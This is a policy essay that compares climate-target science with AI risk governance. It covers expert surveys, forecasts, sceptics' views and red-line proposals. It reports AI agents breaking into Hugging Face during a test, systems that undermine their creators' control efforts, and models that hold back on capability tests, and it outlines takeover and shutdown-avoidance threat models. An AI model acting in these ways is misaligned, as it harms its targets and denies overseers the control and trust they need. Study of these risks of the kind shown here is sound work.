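In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) write that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target. They see little evidence of a single global threshold between safety and danger. The number of very hot days, for example, rises steeply, about sixfold with 1 °C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2 °C, but no one temperature stands out as the place to stop. They compare the target to a speed limit, which balances costs, benefits and risks and could reasonably have been somewhat higher or lower.

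Scientists and policymakers nevertheless found it convenient to attribute the target to each other. NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* quotes a history of the target: "Policy makers have treated it as a scientific result, scientists as a political issue." This protected the target from criticism, but it also meant that nobody had to defend the balance of costs and harms behind it.

Knutti and colleagues regard temperature as the best quantity for a target. Scientists have measured it for more than a century, understand how human activity changes it and can explain it easily. It also rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions since industrialisation, so any temperature limit implies a carbon budget. Oppenheimer and Petsonk see advantages in limiting greenhouse gas concentrations, which fluctuate less and change before temperature does. The political scientist David Victor went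 further, telling National Geographic in 2014 that the 2 °C figure "isn't very well connected to the damage humans are doing to the climate". In *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (2016), Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann defended the Paris limits as a fair reflection of the science.

Governments agreed on a number but left its meaning partly open. Knutti and colleagues point out that governments had not settled whether temperature could temporarily exceed the limit. The baseline was also unclear, since "pre-industrial" can mean 1750, before global temperature records began, or the period from 1850 to 1900.

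Warming is now close to the lower limit. The World Meteorological Organization put the average global temperature for 2024 at about 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 level. One year above 1.5 °C does not breach the Paris limit, which refers to long-term averages without natural variability. A team led by the climate scientist Piers Forster estimated that human activity had caused about 1.36 °C of warming by 2024 and was adding roughly 0.27 °C per decade. At that pace, human-caused warming would reach 1.5 °C around 2029 and 2 °C in the late 2040s. Although almost every government accepted a clear limit, emissions are not on a path to stay within it.

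### Consensus can understate danger

In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that the search for consensus had led the IPCC to give too little weight to poorly understood extremes. Their main example was the treatment of ice sheets in the IPCC's report of that year. The report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but the range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, which models could not yet represent. The report disclosed this omission, but the range was easier to quote than the caveat. Scientists knew very little about these changes in ice flow. Oppenheimer and Petsonk had cited estimates that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate after about 2 °C of further warming or only after about 10 °C.

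Keynyn Brysse and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the problem was more general. They compared past projections with later observations and concluded that climate scientists had tended to underpredict important changes, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". They blamed professional norms of restraint and scepticism, which may lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a mild one.

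The history of the embers fits this account. Zommers and colleagues report that the risk assigned to a given temperature has generally increased with each assessment. Marbaix and colleagues found that some boundaries moved by about 1 °C between the fifth and sixth reports, a large shift when the two Paris limits are only half a degree apart. If early errors had been random, later authors should have lowered the risk estimates about as often as they raised them. But the increases may reflect new evidence rather than timidity, since earlier authors may have judged correctly what the research of their time could support.

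IPCC authors have also erred towards alarm. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how the 2007 report falsely predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. The claim passed the full review, and the IPCC changed its procedures as a result. A government therefore cannot simply assume that the true danger is worse than a consensus report suggests, but it can ask which processes the report leaves out and how bad those could be.

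### Can scientists see a tipping point coming?

A tipping point is a level of stress at which a system shifts into another state and does not readily return. A limit set just below such a point would be easier to justify than 2 °C, if scientists could locate the point in advance. Knutti and colleagues note that scientists generally know more about the consequences of crossing these thresholds than about where they lie.

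One way to detect an approaching tipping point is to check whether a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose the system returns to its normal state at a rate *λ* while random weather keeps pushing it away with strength *σ*. In the simplest model, its fluctuations have a variance of *σ*²/(2*λ*), and the correlation between measurements taken a time *t* apart is *e*^(−*λt*). As the tipping point approaches, *λ* falls towards zero, so the fluctuations grow and each measurement resembles the last more closely. Researchers can look for both changes without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

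The most disputed application concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep Europe mild. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, applied the method to about 150 years of indirect evidence and estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2057 if emissions continued as usual. They acknowledged that the record only marginally met the conditions for a warning. A longer record makes a trend in the fluctuations easier to detect, but the system may tip before researchers have collected enough data, and a random disturbance can tip it early.

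The IPCC had been more reassuring in 2021, though it had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, then simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model and found that the statistical signals depended on the period they analysed. They proposed a physical indicator instead, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. They concluded from observations that the real circulation is on the way to tipping, but their abstract gives no date.

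Early-warning signals can also fail in ways that could mislead a government. In the simulation in *Deep ocean early warning signals of an Atlantic MOC collapse* (2014), the circulation collapsed in year 874, and neither variance nor correlation gave any warning. Another indicator gave a warning in year 738, but the signal lasted only 44 years and ended 92 years before the collapse. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, shows that the currents might fail region by region. In his model, different measurements then show different trends, which makes it hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when. Sonia Kéfi and colleagues found in 2013 that the same statistical signals can also precede gradual, harmless changes.

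This research has given governments reason to worry that the Atlantic circulation could collapse, but scientists do not yet agree on the temperature or date at which it might. Nobody has measured such a collapse directly, so researchers must test their indicators on simulations and evidence from the distant past.

### A shorter route from experts to limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, connects expert findings to binding limits much more directly. It originally scheduled a freeze on the main ozone-depleting chemicals, then a 50% cut. Since 1990 its member governments have had to reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.

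Governments can then tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the treaty's list. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The new schedule binds every member without further ratification. In 1990 governments used this procedure to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

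The panels report to a meeting that can change the schedules, although they do not set the schedules themselves. An IPCC report has no comparable effect, because under the Paris Agreement each country decides its own emission cuts. The ozone negotiators also had an easier task, because a few companies made the chemicals and industry could develop substitutes for most uses, whereas the whole economy depended on fossil fuels.

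### What carries over to AI

The separation between assessors and negotiators also applies to AI, and the UN has already copied it by giving its AI panel and its policy forum different jobs. The history of 2 °C suggests that this works only if politicians say openly that a limit is their choice and explain which harms they have decided to accept, because otherwise nobody is accountable for that decision.

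Graded confidence would be easy to adopt. An AI assessment body could report "limited evidence, low agreement" on how much models help a novice make a pathogen, which would be more useful to a government than "poorly understood". For conditional findings, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest rating the cause and the effect separately, because authors may be sure of the effect but unsure of the cause. An AI panel could follow this advice by reporting high confidence that an AI system outside human control with access to a power grid would do severe damage, and low confidence in any estimate of how likely that situation is.

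AI has no equivalent of global temperature. A model's skill at cyberattacks, its usefulness to someone making a weapon and its tendency to ignore instructions do not add up to one quantity. Nobody has established how the risk of catastrophe rises with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so there is no good vertical axis for an AI version of the "burning embers" diagram. Separate diagrams for separate dangers might be possible, but each would need a measure that, like a degree of warming, kept the same meaning over time, even as models improved.

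Climate scientists also had decades to settle on a limit. Nearly 40 years passed between Nordhaus's first suggestion and the Paris Agreement, and thermometer records of global temperature go back to about 1850. The IPCC's two review rounds alone normally take about 16 weeks, and the length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled in not much more time than that. An AI panel that copied the whole procedure would describe models that developers had already replaced. Statistical warnings also need long records, and 150 years of data were barely enough for the Atlantic, so any early warning for AI would have to come from direct tests of what models can do.

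Observations of AI systems are also less public than observations of the climate. Several institutions calculate global temperature independently, without needing permission from oil companies, while outside testers of a frontier model mostly depend on its developer's voluntary cooperation.

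## Which catastrophic risks experts agree on, and how likely they think them

No single quantity measures how dangerous an AI model is, so anyone who wants to limit the danger has to start from a list of possible harms. Experts, officials and companies have written several. They agree closely about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, much less about harms to society, and least about how likely each harm is.

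### Where the lists overlap

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into eight categories, grouped under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It specifies four risks that developers who follow it must assess for their most advanced models. In China, a national standards committee published the much broader AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) as guidance. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, wrote their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) for developers to adopt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks for their own models, and the table uses OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version.

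| Risk | International AI Safety Report 2026 | EU Code | China's Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, as AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
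| Social stability | No separate entry | Not among the four | Yes | Only within a general class of systemic risks | No | No |
| Jobs and inequality | Jobs | Not among the four | Yes | Only within a general class of systemic risks | No | No |
| Concentration of power | No separate entry | Not among the four | No separate entry | Only within a general class of systemic risks | No | No |

OpenAI covers loss of control under *self-improvement*, a model's ability to speed up AI research, which could let capabilities grow faster than people can check them. The dangers that all six documents name depend heavily on what a model can do, so a developer can test for them before release. However, the six documents are not independent. For example, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the International AI Safety Report, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reviewed it.

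Manipulation is harder to classify as a catastrophic risk because its harm builds up over many conversations and people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks and chose to address it through its rules for users. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list five months later.

China's framework also covers threats to social order. Officials could apply that category to political speech that European law protects, so a red line against "destabilising" AI would mean different things in different countries. The term "systemic risk" also varies in meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society, while EU law uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A bioweapon built with AI would therefore fall under systemic risk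 in EU law and under malicious use in the safety report.

Inequality and concentration of power depend less on a model's abilities than on who owns it and how societies respond, and no test before release can measure those factors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nevertheless warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

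The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, took such dangers as seriously as weapons. In a Delphi study, participants give estimates, see how the group answered and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for five of the risks, even if people took pragmatic measures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Neither developer's framework covers environmental harm, inequality or the centralisation of power.

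### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 on the probability of catastrophic risks from AI. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It included a question on the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Even among the majority of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

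AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of the replies. The median answer to the same question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump this much when a modest share of respondents become more worried. Over a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

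The 2023 survey's 15% response rate is a serious weakness. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that critics underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Selection can matter a great deal. When *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard event, the median answer was about 50%. The new AI Impacts sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Its answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

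Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Respondents to the latest edition of the survey expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment are probably sensitive to wording as well, especially since they combine two outcomes that a respondent might judge quite differently.

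*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London (UCL) survey, asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Tech Brew (2025) adds that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks. These findings need not contradict the results above, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about harm that is already happening. Similarly, 83% of the AI Impacts respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so of a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination,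 privacy and labour rights.

Researchers who accept the risk also disagree about what to do. The AI Impacts respondents mostly wanted more safety research (72%), but split almost evenly over which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the Hugging Face attack, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to prove it.

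### Experts against practised forecasters

Knowing how AI works does not make someone good at estimating rare events, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American non-profit, compares experts with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which both groups made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other.

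FRI followed this in 2023 with a smaller *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Since 2025 FRI has also run a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (FRI, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 from all three projects. The tournament figures come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* and the panel's from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

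| Project | Outcome by 2100 | More worried group | Less worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | AI experts: 12% | Superforecasters: 2.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | AI experts: 3% | Superforecasters: 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Worried group: 20% | Sceptics: 0.12% |
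| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | AI experts: 5% | Superforecasters: 2.4% |

Differences in who took part may explain much of the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament. There, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. The experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' in the tournament, but only about twice as high in the 2026 panel. The two projects questioned different people, so the fall in the experts' median from 12% to 5% does not prove that experts became less worried.

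A good forecasting record does not settle who is right either. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. FRI later found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

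The adversarial collaboration tested whether discussion would bring the two groups closer, but after eight weeks their views had hardly changed. Both thought very powerful AI likely this century, and their estimates of a terrible outcome within a thousand years were fairly close, at about 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. FRI also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that might narrow the disagreement. The best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down, but FRI calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Governments therefore probably can't count on the next few years of evidence to produce agreement on the probability of catastrophe.

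Estimates also differ widely because studies define catastrophe differently. The Delphi participants gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual, while the median expert on FRI's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.3%. The Delphi study counted more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane has caused that much damage. FRI's question set the threshold at about 830 million deaths.

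A government could accept the lowest median estimate in FRI's survey and still decide that the risk was too high. That estimate, from superforecasters, is a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030. Multiplied by 830 million deaths, it gives an expected loss of about 830,000 lives, although a median is only a rough basis for this calculation.

Narrower questions produce estimates that are more useful to a government. In an FRI study that Longterm Wiki summarises, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain milestones. Because the estimate is for a specific harm, period and AI capability, an authority could compare it with a risk threshold and ask which safeguards would reduce the risk.

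Severin Field surveyed 111 experts in 2025 to try to explain why they are divided. He found that some regard AI as a tool that people control, and others as an agent that may escape control. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

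Researchers may worry more once they study the arguments. It is equally possible that those who already worry are more likely to study them, since people who find an idea implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The sceptics' case

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the analyst Holden Karnofsky, who writes that AI systems will develop unintended aims, then deceive and overpower people to achieve them. In a simple model, such a takeover has three steps: AI systems develop these aims, become able to overpower people, and escape every attempt to stop them. Sceptics dispute each step. Someone who gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at a takeover probability of about 22%, while someone who gives each step 10% arrives at 0.1%. These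 totals are close to the medians in the adversarial collaboration, although the participants may not have reasoned this way.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most complete case in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, since hospitals, banks and power companies need evidence that it is reliable before they trust it. They argue that a system that pursued its goals in dangerous ways would fail in less important jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

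Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A very capable system can do little harm if people restrict its permissions, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down, as they do with other unreliable components of complex systems. Making the model itself safe is much less useful, in their view, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on information the model doesn't have. For example, someone could ask for a marketing email and use it for fraud. They would rather strengthen the defences around AI, such as email filters and the detection of disease outbreaks, than confine advanced AI to a few companies, which would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

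Kapoor and Narayanan reject the usual predictions about catastrophic risks, but both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which covers those risks. Kapoor belonged to its writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that today's methods will lead to dangerous AI. He argues that language models learn mainly from text and lack lasting memory, a real ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world, so making them larger won't bring them to human level. He also rejects the assumption that intelligence includes a wish to dominate. He says people have that wish because they evolved as a social species, whereas engineers can choose a machine's objectives and build in limits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of doom as below 0.01% and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's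 as 99.9%.

Other critics object that the predictions lack a mechanism. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says that having a design for a lethal virus is far from having a working virus, because the order of assembly, temperature and surroundings all have to be right. Extinction would be even harder to cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that survivors would be widely scattered and would depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI process that destroyed global institutions would need a further mechanism to kill everyone. This weakens predictions of extinction but doesn't rule out a disaster that kills hundreds of millions.

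Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory for calculating a probability. Experience would also be slow to correct their estimates. If one person gives catastrophe a 10% chance over the next decade and another gives it 0.1%, a decade without catastrophe favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.999/0.9). Some people who give high estimates concede much of this. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

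### Speed, power and defences

Worried experts can accept several of these points and still think the danger is serious. How serious it is depends largely on how fast AI improves, whether greater capability brings power, and whether defences keep up.

Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected systems close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across most kinds of mental work, within a few years. The median forecast for AGI from FRI's expert panel was 2050. Optimists and pessimists in FRI's 2026 survey agreed that slower progress would considerably lower the risk, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe roughly doubled when FRI told them to assume rapid progress.

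But expectations of faster progress do not explain why experts worry more than superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. They expected AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did, and they expected AGI three years earlier. Superforecasters must therefore be more confident that society can cope with powerful AI.

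The comparison with electricity is weakest where AI helps to build better AI. A developer can use a new model in its own laboratory at once, without waiting for hospitals or banks to trust it. If each generation of models sped up research on the next, progress could accelerate sharply in what researchers call an *intelligence explosion*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that laboratories also face bottlenecks, such as the time and hardware needed for experiments.

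The Hugging Face attack supports both sides in the disagreement about power. It happened during a test, which is evidence against the assumption that unsafe systems will reveal themselves in unimportant jobs. But the protections that failed were ordinary ones that Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to improve, and people stopped the agents.

AI systems may not need to seize power if people give it to them. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, warns in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. His argument does not depend on AI wanting to dominate, so LeCun's point about evolution does not apply to it. Similarly, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies to Xing in the Scripps News report that an AI system without hands could trick a person into building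 and releasing a virus. That person would still face the practical obstacles Xing describes.

Defences probably keep pace with AI-enabled attacks better in some fields than in others. A company can repair a software flaw within days and use AI to find the next one, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months. An expert could therefore trust defenders to manage AI-driven cyberattacks and still want a strict red line for biology. Open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, so once an ability appears in a closed model, defenders have about that long to prepare before attackers can get it in an open-weight one.

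Experts disagree about how widely the most capable AI will spread. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 experts how many actors would be able to develop it in 2035. Of these, 46% expected a few, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. The first answer depends on progress continuing to require enormous computing power, and the second on cheaper methods appearing. Governments can enforce limits by supervising developers if only a few companies can build such systems, but the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend become much more important if dozens of groups can.

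### Priorities outside the leading AI states

Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the UN consulted governments, companies, academics and civil society for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group whose first priority was *capacity-building*, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

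The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Bengio and colleagues say that probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A minister in a country where few people use AI may therefore see being left behind as a more certain harm than a catastrophe that experts give a 5% chance of happening by 2100.

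In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, some panellists argued that AI could close the usual route out of poverty, moving from less productive jobs to more productive ones, and that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries. A government with that concern would rank inequality high among severe risks, but the companies' frameworks do not mention it.

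In his foreword to the International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness". He calls for fair access to computing power and responsible openness of models. That openness could conflict with a red line against releasing the files of models above some level of biological skill. Such a rule might prevent an attack, but it would also deny those models to countries that cannot afford to build their own.

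The consultation is weak evidence of what the world's governments want, because participants chose whether to respond and a ranking does not show how much a group cares about its second choice. Groups that ranked capacity first may still care about catastrophe. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without that expertise, a government that signed an international limit would have to rely on the developers, or on the two states where nearly all of them work, to report whether any model had crossed it.

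## Red lines and the hard cases they must decide

Experts in rival countries worry about the same few dangers from AI: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Since 2024, several groups of scientists and campaigners have turned these worries into short, fairly similar lists of red lines that AI must never cross. The difficulty is deciding whether a particular model has crossed one.

### Use, behaviour and capability

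A red line on *use* bars people from doing something with AI, whatever the system can do. A red line on *behaviour* bars the system from doing it, even when a user asks. A red line on *capability* bars anyone from building a system that could do it.

Suppose a model has learned enough virology to help make a dangerous virus. A use line makes it a crime to seek that help but doesn't restrict the model itself. A behaviour line requires the developer to make the model refuse, even when the user disguises the request. A capability line requires the developer to keep the knowledge out of the model, or remove it, and then show that it is gone. A model that could help but always refuses satisfies the behaviour line and breaks the capability line. This difference matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it until it stops refusing.

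Campaigners often treat behaviour and capability as one category. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, divides red lines into only uses and behaviours. One of its behaviour lines would bar an AI agent from tracking the neighbours' movements, even if its owner wanted this for security. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in 2025, describe behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is closer to capability. The Future Society, a non-profit, lists applications, capabilities and behaviours separately in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, its record of a workshop in London in December 2025.

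Capability lines are the hardest to state because what a model can do also depends on its tools, money and time, and on the skill of the person using it. A phrase such as "able to carry out a cyberattack" is incomplete without those conditions. A model could even cross the line after its release, with no change to its files, if someone wrote better software for it to use.

Capability lines are also the hardest to police. One documented case can show an inspector that a person broke a use line or that a model broke a behaviour line, but an inspector has to test for an ability. A successful test proves that the model has it, while a failed test may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions or that the model held back. Developers also tend to learn what a model can do after training it, when a model that breaks the line already exists. To hold a capability line, they would need to forecast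 what a training run will produce or pause for tests along the way.

Scientists who fear catastrophe keep proposing capability lines because the alternatives depend on people or models complying. A use line works by deterrence, and the OECD essay argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. A behaviour line fails if one attacker finds a way around the model's refusals. Neither problem arises if no model has the prohibited capability.

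### The scientists' statements

Participants in IDAIS's second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, proposed five red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Beijing red line | What it limits | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Capability | How much assistance, and how large an improvement |
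| No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Behaviour | "Unduly" |
| No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Mainly capability, judged by its effect on people | "Substantially", and whether the person helped is a novice or a state laboratory |
| No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capability | The size of the loss and the strength of the target |
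| No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines | Capability | "Consistently" |

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names 24 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and Yao, as well as the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google signed. On the second day, the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by the organisers, describes the officials as enthusiastic, but that does not commit them to anything.

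The signatories thought governments could enforce these red lines only under demanding conditions. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Auditors would check each country's rules against a global standard, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. The burden of proof would fall on developers. The IDAIS participants also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and wanted testing methods ready before there was a meaningful risk that a line would be crossed.

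For cyberattacks, the methods were not ready in time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own in the summer of 2026. Whether they crossed the Beijing red line depends on how much loss counts as serious, and nobody had set a figure.

IDAIS met again in Venice in September 2024 to discuss enforcement. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduced early-warning thresholds. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve that analysis before any further training or release. The signatories, who this time included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, did not specify where the thresholds should lie or what probability would count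 as safe. They also acknowledged, six months after Beijing, that "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" was needed. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, nevertheless claimed in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements for their policies.

In Shanghai in July 2025 the participants turned to deception. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to the IDAIS organisers' summary, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. This shifted the emphasis from a system's capabilities to its actions. Inspectors can verify actions more easily, but a ban on actions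 would permit a system that could escape human control as long as it had not yet tried. The 32 signatories included Bowman again and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

### The Global Call and the statement on self-improvement

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre founded by Stuart Russell. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) counted over 200 people and 70 organisations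 as signatories at the launch. The campaign now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

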